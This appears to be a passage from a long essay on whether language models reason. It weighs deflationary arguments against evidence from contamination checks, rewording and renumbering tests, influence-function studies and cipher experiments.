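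They think an argument of this kind succeeds only if it comes with evidence that a system of that description is incapable of the thing in question. There are mathematical results of roughly this sort about what a model can compute in one pass, before it writes anything down. They object to settling the matter from general facts that hold before training begins, such as the architecture and the learning objective. They want evidence about what trained models do and how they do it internally. Behaviour alone may not be enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and such a machine would pass any test of its answers.

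Next-token prediction also explains very little about particular results, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects that it doesn't clearly answer straightforward questions about a model's output. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that three differently trained models diverged on the same task, and notes that nobody could have derived this from the fact that all three predict tokens.

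### The detective novel

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In a conversation with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective announces who the criminal is, and the network has to predict the name. Sutskever argues that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. He thinks that a network that predicts text very well must have learned something about the process that produced the text, including the world that the text describes.

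The example shows that next-token prediction can be as hard as any problem that people write about, but not how a model solves it. If there are ten suspects, a model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of 2.3 nats on that word. If it has learned the convention that the culprit is someone helpful whom nobody suspects, and therefore gives the right name a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 nats. The convention has then removed 70% of the loss without the model using the clues. A published novel also has reviews and plot summaries, so the name may have appeared in the model's training data. And the name is one word in perhaps 100,000, so training rewards this particular deduction very weakly. The same skills would help predict many other words, which makes the reward larger, but we would still have to find out whether training produced them.

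One system can also predict better than another without reasoning better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a finding that language models predict ordinary web text better than people do. The models' advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge. People can reason despite being poor at the prediction task.

Sutskever was more careful about reasoning than many who repeat his example. In the same conversation, he said that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of its other capabilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to such networks being useful. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarises him as suggesting that reasoning is hard to define and might still be to come. His example, the parody about evolution and the piano all establish that a next-token predictor could reason, but they are not evidence that a given model does.

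### The deflationary case without the word "only"

Some sceptics have much better arguments than the one from the training objective. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Bender and Koller (2020), whose paper *Climbing towards NLU* states exactly what they think is missing. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and the intentions that people use them to communicate. Those intentions concern something outside language. A system trained only on form has access to only one side of this relation, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

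They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict how B replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages, and A reads meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no idea what A is talking about.

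Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give usable advice in such emergencies, so the story's prediction about behaviour has turned out to be wrong. Its claim about meaning could still be true, since A might be doing all the interpreting.

It is less clear that the claim was about reasoning. Bender and Koller write that the bear problem requires a mapping from words to things "as well as reasoning", which treats them as separate abilities, and the conclusion of the syllogism about Gilfred the squirgle follows without any such mapping. They narrow the argument further by defining the meaning of a Java program as the function from inputs to outputs that it computes. A model rewarded when its code passes tests gets information about that function, so by their definition it is no longer trained on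 form alone.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, concentrate on abduction, which is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn might infer that it rained. A careful reasoner then compares this with other explanations, such as a sprinkler, and looks for further evidence. A chatbot asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then pick the battery. Floridi and colleagues say that this only looks like abduction. On their account, the training text is full of explanations that people reached by reasoning, and the model reproduces their form through a "stochastic" process, meaning one that works by probabilities.

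Randomness contributes little to this argument. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that what counts as random depends on the level of description. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss lands heads, his clothes look random to everyone who didn't see the coin. Developers can also remove the randomness by making a program always choose the most likely token, but that wouldn't settle whether the program reasons.

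Their more important claim is that models propose explanations without testing them. They call one symptom "over-abduction": a model offers an explanation when a person would say that the evidence is insufficient. This difference is real and measurable. Their replies to objections are weaker. They suggest that a model that beats people at a reasoning task may have been trained on many similar examples, but they don't check the training data. They also reply that a model that writes hidden intermediate tokens before answering is still completing tokens, which is true but only redescribes the process.

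Approximate retrieval is easier to test. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares a language model to a candidate facing the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The question may have revealed something about analytical skill the first time anyone asked it. Now it mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has, in effect, studied all of them. The model rebuilds an answer token by token from everything similar, rather than looking up a stored one as a database would, which is why it can produce text nobody has written before and also why it makes things up.

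Kambhampati's group wanted to make retrieval harder without changing the problem. They tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, its performance collapsed. Ordinary planning programs can still solve the disguised problems. This is good evidence that GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, and thinking about the training objective could not have provided that evidence.

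To be testable, the hypothesis must rule out some possible results. Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" and GPT-3.5 roughly a 3001-gram model. This fairly describes their inputs and outputs, but a program that really counted runs of 3,001 tokens would have no counts for almost any prompt, so the label leaves open how the model produces its output. He also says that if a model improves after extra training on planning problems, the training has merely turned planning into retrieval. He may be right, but if every improvement from training counts as retrieval, no result could count against the hypothesis. Renaming does provide a test, because a model that does just as well with unfamiliar names can't be relying on the familiar ones.

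Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks intermediate tokens work like mumbling to jog one's memory, because they fill the context with text that makes a useful continuation more likely. He places the process "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and says that models "probably" don't learn the relevant algorithm "most of the time". This is much less absolute than his 2024 position that nothing gave him a compelling reason to believe that models reason.

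The strongest deflationary case starts from the fact that the training text contains the written results of a vast amount of human reasoning. A model can predict a lot of text by recombining those results, and this may be easier to learn than the methods that produced them. If models do that, they should succeed on familiar problems and fail when a small change makes the familiar answer wrong. Researchers have found many such failures. This argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. It doesn't assume that prediction excludes reasoning, and new evidence could overturn it.

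### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, defend a position in between. They think that a model extrapolates from its training data and that the prompt determines which part of the data it extrapolates from, which they call context-directed extrapolation. For example, if the prompt is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model produces 12. The examples suggest an unusual task, adding two numbers and then adding 1, and the model applies it to a new pair of numbers.

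They say this refutes the idea that models just output the most likely next token, because the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11. It refutes only a version of the idea that ignores the rest of the prompt. Given the two examples, 12 is the likely continuation, much as "15" became likely once the earlier examples had shown that # meant multiplication. So the case is evidence against copying but not against conditional probability estimation.

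Their more distinctive claim is that language models' ability stops at Understand, the second of three levels they take from a taxonomy that educators use: Remember, Understand and Apply. A student who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar verbs has reached Understand. Apply, as they use it, means working with new cases when nobody has pointed out the relevant generalisation, as a linguist does when working out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language. When a prompt contains worked examples, they argue, the person who chose them has already done the applying.

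Some of their evidence fits extrapolation well, which predicts partial success that depends on the training data. After a random sequence in which token B once followed token A, models tend to produce B when A comes up again. They can't have memorised a random sequence, so they aren't just recalling text, but they do this less well with tokens that are rare in the training data. Similarly, accuracy drops when researchers switch arithmetic from base 10 to base 9, yet stays above chance. Pure recall should have failed completely, and a fully general procedure should have done equally well with rare tokens and in base 9.

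Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues accept a test as evidence of Apply only if neither memory nor context-directed extrapolation could explain the result. But anything a model has learned came from training, and that would include a fully general method of addition. Unless they specify how far from the data extrapolation can reach, they could attribute any success to it. They also held that reasoning models such as o1 were not fundamentally different from earlier ones. Since then, models have proved open conjectures, which is hard to fit into a level that consists of skills such as classifying, comparing and explaining.

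### What each definition decides in advance

Part of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning", and some definitions settle the answer before anyone runs a test.

Sutskever deliberately defined reasoning loosely, as thinking about something a bit longer and getting a better answer. By that standard, reasoning models reason, since their extra text improves their scores, but so does a program that makes a hundred random guesses and keeps one that passes a check. The definition in Quanta Magazine's essay requires a sound conclusion reached through intermediate steps that logically follow from each other. This excludes bad reasoning, and it seems to exclude the inference from wet grass to rain as well.

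Kambhampati asks for "principled" reasoning, in which a shortcut counts only if the reasoner can establish from first principles that it is correct. That is a sensible demand to make of a planning program that people will rely on, but many people would fail it. In an experiment that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite, non-experts found a working plan for 78% of Blocks World problems, which is far better than GPT-4 did but well short of a guarantee. If people reason in Blocks World, then reasoning there doesn't require a guarantee. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a different criterion, which excludes any task that developers trained the model to do, so a program that beats everyone at chess because it trained on chess doesn't qualify. Because companies keep their training data confidential, it would be hard to show that any model meets this criterion.

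Floridi and colleagues require explanations to rest on truth, meaning and verification. A text-only model without tools fails that requirement whatever answers it gives. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) reject the related requirement that a reasoner have an internal model of the world. They say it confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, and that mathematics and logic need only explicit rules.

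Their own definition is the most exact of the group. They treat reasoning as a search through intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, each s is a state and each f is a step. The process stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. It counts as reasoning only if the intermediate states determine both which step comes next and when to stop, so having several steps isn't enough.

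One simple procedure that meets the condition is to halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 8 takes 3 steps, starting from 6 takes 8, and starting from 7 takes 16. A system that always performed 5 steps would get all three wrong.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right. Memorization is near-exact reproduction of training text, and it works only if the wording changes slightly or not at all. For example, answering a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof depends on having seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance". Comprehension, in their sense, is association between tokens, and it still works when the text is paraphrased. When a question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, the association between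 "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

Under this definition, the halving-and-tripling routine counts as reasoning, even though a person could do it mechanically. Adding two four-digit numbers column by column apparently doesn't, because the steps come in the same order and stop at the same place whatever the digits are. "Grokking" is a network's delayed jump, late in training, from getting only its training problems right to getting new ones right as well. The paper classes even this as comprehension rather than reasoning. So a network could find a method that works for every problem of a certain size and still not count as reasoning, because the method has a fixed number of steps.

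One also cannot sort questions into these categories just by reading them. Nwadike and colleagues say that an item from a logic test requires reasoning, but their own remarks on contamination show why this depends on who is answering. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by something more like muscle memory.

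The working definition given at the outset isn't neutral either. It counts column addition as reasoning, and it doesn't require contact with the world, a guarantee of correctness, or a method learned without training. It does require steps that also work on "unfamiliar" problems of "the same kind", but both phrases are vague, so anyone who claims that a model reasons has to say what they mean by them. For example, "GPT-4 can reason" is too vague to test, but "GPT-4 solves Blocks World problems by a method that doesn't depend on what the blocks and actions are called" is specific enough, and Kambhampati's group showed that it was false.

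### Four explanations of one correct answer

Suppose pencils come in boxes of 12, Ana buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils, and a model correctly answers that she has 69 left. There are at least four ways it could have got there:

- **Recalled text.** The training data contained this problem with its answer.
- **A matched template.** The wording resembles many school problems in which one multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third.
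- **A collection of partial rules.** The model has many rules that each cover some cases, for instance that "gives away" usually means subtraction, or that a number ending in 4 minus one ending in 5 ends in 9.
- **A general procedure.** The model keeps track of what happens to Ana's pencils, by steps that would work for any problem of this kind.

Approximate retrieval corresponds mostly to recalled text and templates. Context-directed extrapolation corresponds to templates and partial rules. Only the general procedure clearly meets the working definition of reasoning, though a good collection of partial rules partly meets it.

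An experimenter can reword the problem, change its numbers, or lengthen it with more purchases and gifts. The experimenter can also make the right answer improbable by writing a problem that resembles familiar ones with a different answer. If Ana gives away 15 of her brother's pencils, she still has 84, but problems that look like this nearly always call for subtraction. This problem can help distinguish a template from a general procedure, whereas changing the numbers only exposes recalled text.

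The predictions below concern accuracy over many problems, since a single answer is weak evidence. They also describe pure cases, while a real model may well recall famous puzzles, use templates for common ones and calculate the rest. A general procedure can still make errors. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, accuracy is 95% over five steps and 61% over fifty. A big enough collection of partial rules would match a general procedure on any finite test, so only evidence about the model's internal workings could then distinguish the two.

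| Explanation | Reworded | Renumbered | Lengthened | Made improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled text | Survives small edits, fails after a thorough rewrite | Gives the old answer, 69 | Gives the old answer or a guess | Gives the familiar answer, 69 |
| Matched template | Works while the wording still resembles the usual kind, fails with unfamiliar terms | Works, if the model can do the arithmetic | Fails abruptly once a step has no place in the template | Applies the usual template and gets 69 |
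| Collection of partial rules | Mostly works, with repeatable errors on certain phrasings | Works for some ranges of numbers and not others | Gets worse unevenly, as more steps fall outside the rules | Mixed: right where a rule covers the twist, otherwise drawn to 69 |
| General procedure | Little change, apart from misreadings | Little change, apart from slips with larger numbers | Declines smoothly, at about the rate that errors per step imply | Mostly gives 84, with perhaps a slight pull towards 69 |

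## Checking whether the training data could have supplied the answer

If the training data contained the problem about Ana's pencils and its answer, a model's reply of "69" is poor evidence of how the model reached it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or very similar ones, in the training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. When the data contain the test questions themselves, the model may be able to answer from memory alone. If the data contain only a lot of practice problems of the same type, the model can't recall the answers, but it may have learned a template. Most checks look for the test questions themselves, which are easier to find.

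### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the question. This works only if the developer has published the data, and the companies behind the leading chatbots haven't. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its Olmo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data for word-for-word matches with a model's output.

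This kind of search can miss the source of copied text that has been slightly edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables, which interrupt the run of matching text. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source.

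Two problems can also have the same solution but hardly any words in common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers' usual filters mostly look for shared runs of words or characters, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Filtering had also missed word-for-word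 copies of about half of a logic benchmark in one Olmo 3 dataset, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches for each problem and the judge missed some true duplicates.

On the other hand, false alarms could have made the CodeForces figure too high. The judge checked 100 or more matches per problem, so even a 1% false alarm rate would leave 63% of problems with at least one false duplicate. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches there were duplicates.

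Training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, raised its accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the duplicated half and the half without duplicates. In a more realistic test, the training data contained 4 duplicates of each duplicated problem per 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after training without duplicates.

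Recall can't explain gains on problems that had no duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow" because scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was already close to chance on that benchmark. Duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on a different set of programming problems from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that contamination confounds benchmark gains without making them illusory, which seems right. Either a matched template or a general procedure would improve results on new problems of the same kind.

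### Asking for the rest of the question

When the training data are secret, a tester can give the model the opening words of a question and see whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, made up a different question about divisors.

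Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Both models scored 0% on a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen's release. The 0% score shows that Qwen's earlier result wasn't simply due to mathematics questions having easily guessed wording.

An exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on the question, as long as enough of the question is missing. When only the last fifth was missing, Llama completed 3 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, which are newer than the model, probably because contest problems often end in stock phrases such as "Find m + n". A match also doesn't show that the model recalled the answer. Qwen answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, but in the example above it first restored the question, then worked through a solution.

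A model's failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence that the question is new. A model that trained on a paraphrase may still benefit from it without being able to reproduce the original wording. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that altered copies of test questions can raise scores almost as much as clean practice material. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) reports that translated copies are also hard to catch by matching text. Other detectors look for unusually high token probabilities, which are typical of text that a model has trained on. Both papers report that this signal may be much weaker for the huge datasets used in pretraining, and that post-training can erase it.

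Another approach is to delete information that the question needs. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In one puzzle, two questions depend on the Pali word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example. Three leading models often still answered correctly after the researchers removed such examples, even though they were instructed to abstain if information was missing. The answers may have come from outside the puzzle, but a model could know some Pali without having seen the puzzle. In other languages, it might reconstruct a missing word from related forms.

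### New problems and private ones

If a problem was written after training ended, its exact text can't be in the training data. Annual contests such as the AIME are a convenient source of new problems. Given 60% of the text of each AIME question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the rest for 20% of the questions from 2024 and none from 2025.

A program can also generate new problems. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and found that Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as expected if each step carries some risk of error. Other researchers had improved Qwen's MATH-500 scores by rewarding its answers at random, and Wu and colleagues used the expressions to investigate why. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen's performance on the new arithmetic but random rewards didn't, so they attribute the original result to contamination. This is plausible, though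 random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new.

Test authors can instead keep their problems private, as with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a fixed set may still leak into training data over time. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and filter it out, but this works only if developers do the filtering and copies of the test keep the marker. Keeping problems private also prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble published ones. A recent or private problem may still resemble an older one that was in the training data.

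### Were the new problems equally hard?

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared published problems with new ones from the theory of computation. The task was to design a deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on where it ends up. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly. They scored 84% to 90% on 90 construction problems that the researchers had found online ("seen"). On 180 problems that the researchers had created and could not find online ("unseen"), GPT-5.1 scored 21%, Gemini 29% and Grok 59%. (None of the exact percentages for construction corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so it is unclear how many each model attempted.)

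Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the seen problems mostly reflects memorization. That conclusion depends on the unseen problems being equally hard, but they look much harder. The seen problems were textbook patterns such as "ends with ab" or "an even number of a's". The researchers rated 41% of the unseen problems as hard. Hard generated problems typically needed an automaton with at least 13 states, and hard handwritten ones typically had several interacting conditions or a story to translate into symbols.

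The paper's main example has the same problem. All three models could build an automaton that accepts strings whose third-to-last symbol is "a", but they failed when the condition applied to the fourth-to-last symbol and "bb" could not come before any "a". The paper calls the change of position minor, but the first automaton needs 2³ = 8 states to remember three symbols, and the smallest one that meets both new conditions has 17. Each state needs a correct transition for "a" and another for "b". A model that gets each transition right 99% of the time would build the smaller automaton correctly 85% of the time and the larger one 71%. Size alone would therefore lower the scores, though probably not to 21%.

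The prompts also told the models not to write out any steps. Even the "chain-of-thought" prompt asked them to think internally and output only the automaton. This restriction probably lowers scores most on long problems. Gemini's score on the unseen problems rose from 29% to 54% when the prompt told it to explore four standard construction methods.

Pure recall doesn't fit the results either. The models solved 21% to 59% of the problems with no published solution, and producing a correct automaton by luck is nearly impossible, so they must have worked something out. The study does show that scores on textbook problems don't reliably predict performance on harder, less familiar ones. Attributing that gap to memorization would require comparing seen and unseen problems of the same size and structure.

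### Changing one number

Editing a known problem keeps its difficulty nearly constant. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited school mathematics problems in 11 languages to test three reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They selected problems that a model had solved without writing any steps in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each, usually by 1 or 2. For example, if Ana gives away 16 pencils instead of 15, she has 68 left, but a model that recalls the original answer would still give 69.

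Without written steps, the models gave the old answer in about 30% of cases, though the rate reached 52% for the smallest model in Swahili. When the models could write out steps, the rate fell almost everywhere, and for the largest model it was below 20% in most languages.

These rates are upper limits on recall. About 10% of the edits didn't change the correct answer, and a small arithmetic error can also produce the old answer. The models had ten attempts per problem, and a problem apparently counted toward the rate if any attempt gave the old answer.

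However, a model that avoids the old answer may still get the new one wrong, and the study didn't report how often the models got it right. In its other test, which reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the largest model solved at least 96% of them in nine of the eleven languages when it could write out steps. It could evidently do this kind of problem, so recalculation is the most likely reason it usually dropped the old answer. The same model therefore seems to both recall and recalculate, and writing out steps makes recalculation more likely.

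### Tracing an answer to training documents

Researchers can ask which parts of the training data affected an answer, instead of looking for copies of the question. In an early attempt, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often each number occurred in the public training text of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then tested the model on multiplication. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The model was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times.

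Razeghi and colleagues' claim that a reasoning model wouldn't do better on numbers that are common in its training data is too strong. Common numbers include round ones such as 10 and 50, which are easier for people too, and a model could follow a real procedure that works less reliably with rarer tokens. But the result is hard to reconcile with a procedure that treats all numbers alike, and average accuracy was only 36%. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

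Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so they approximated the effect as

influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

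where θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how f and L respond to small changes in the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, which were simple mathematics problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents for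 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the low counts weren't just because the answers were absent.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often described a method for answering them. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This overlap was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

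These findings are strong evidence against the explanation that the models recalled these answers from training text. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the models matched a template, because the slope formula is itself something like a template. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and it would not explain why the same documents influenced so many questions.

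Their study left out post-training data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to this data and found that difficult mathematics examples and easy code examples helped with both subjects. This also suggests that models learn something more general than individual answers.

Later work suggests caution about influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or all the support for a certain fact, and retrained small models to confirm that the models had learned the feature or fact from that text. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the same text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the feature or fact. Patterns across many documents are therefore more reliable than conclusions drawn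 from any one of them.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, avoided much of this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on data they controlled. The data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The main model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing type, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none.

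The researchers then repeated part of the training without certain kinds of data. Without worked examples, the model solved 0 of 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Removing isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" reduced the score only to 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the format as well as the method. Rankings of individual blocks of text were inconsistent across training runs, which is another reason to distrust explanations based on single documents.

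The model combined familiar operations in an order that wasn't in its training data, which recall can't explain. But it was accurate only on numbers within the range it had trained on, so it had learned something less general than arithmetic.

### What a contaminated score is worth

Suppose a model that reasons and a model that only recalls text would each answer a leaked question correctly 95% of the time. A correct answer then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. If the figures for a new question were 90% and 5%, a correct answer would multiply the odds in favour of reasoning by 18. Contamination makes the score useless as evidence of reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model can't reason, because the model might have answered correctly without having seen the questions. Testers should therefore discard leaked questions rather than count them as failures.

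## Varying how probable the right answer is

A question that appears nowhere in the training data can still have an answer that looks like ordinary text. If a coded message decodes to a normal English sentence, a model could decode a few letters and fill in the rest with likely text. An experimenter can measure how much this guessing contributes by keeping the method of solution the same and changing only how probable the answer is. A model that decodes letter by letter should do equally well whether or not the message makes sense, but one that guesses likely text should do better when it does.

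McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known tests of this kind in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They also varied how common the input and the task were, and derived their predictions from Bayes' rule.

### Why likely answers should be easier

Bayes' rule relates the probability of an output given an input to the reverse probability:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

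P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it can't affect which one comes out best. The best output is therefore the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the input would be if the output were the right answer. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as text, without considering the input.

The paper's main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13 uses a shift of 13, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, with a likelihood of 1, and all others have a likelihood of 0. An exact decoder would therefore ignore how plausible the message sounds. But a trained network only estimates the likelihoods and rarely gives a wrong answer exactly zero, so several candidates remain and the prior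 affects which one it chooses.

One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". To see how this could happen, suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.9 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.02, and that "changed" is 200 times likelier in that sentence to begin with. If no other word is a serious candidate,

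P(chanted | code) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02 × 200) = 0.9 / 4.9 ≈ 18%

The code favours "chanted" by 45 to 1, but the prior favours "changed" by 200 to 1. Now suppose the model decodes more precisely, with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.0001:

P(chanted | code) = 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.0001 × 200) = 0.999 / 1.019 ≈ 98%

The prior is the same as before, but the code now far outweighs it. McCoy and colleagues set the program to always pick the most likely token, so the first model would get this word wrong every time and the second would get it right every time.

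The less probable the right answer is, the more precision the model needs. If the right answer were a nonsense string competing with a word a million times likelier, even the more precise model would give it a probability of only about 1%. As computation becomes more precise, the effect disappears first for moderately unlikely answers. It would disappear completely only if every wrong answer had a likelihood of exactly zero.

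Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so the prediction depends on the assumption that the likelihoods are noisy. McCoy and colleagues expected the most noise on rare tasks, because training provides few examples of them. They expected rare inputs to matter less, because networks usually generalize to new inputs that resemble old ones.

### The tests on older models

The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, sorting, counting and multiplication. Much better models have since replaced all five, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

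The likely sentences came from a news service. The researchers replaced some words with improbable but grammatical ones to make less likely sentences, then shuffled the words to make very unlikely ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became the meaningless "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers used GPT-2 to measure how likely each sentence was.

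| GPT-4's task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

In the two rot-13 rows, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter thirteen places forward or back gives the same result. Yet GPT-4 got 51% of the likely sentences right when decoding them into English and 21% when encoding them. With the unlikely sentences, where the answer is improbable text in both directions, it got 13% right when decoding and 11% when encoding. The difficulty of shifting letters can't explain this pattern, though decoding may also be a more familiar request than encoding.

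The "chanted" error is less conclusive by itself. In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq", and a model that copied the g unchanged but decoded every other letter would also get "changed". But the researchers tested many sentences in which they had replaced one word with an unlikely one. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the right answer, which random slips wouldn't produce.

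Counting showed a similar effect. When the models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are the numbers people write most. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy followed the frequency of the number more closely than its size.

#### Accuracy by size of shift

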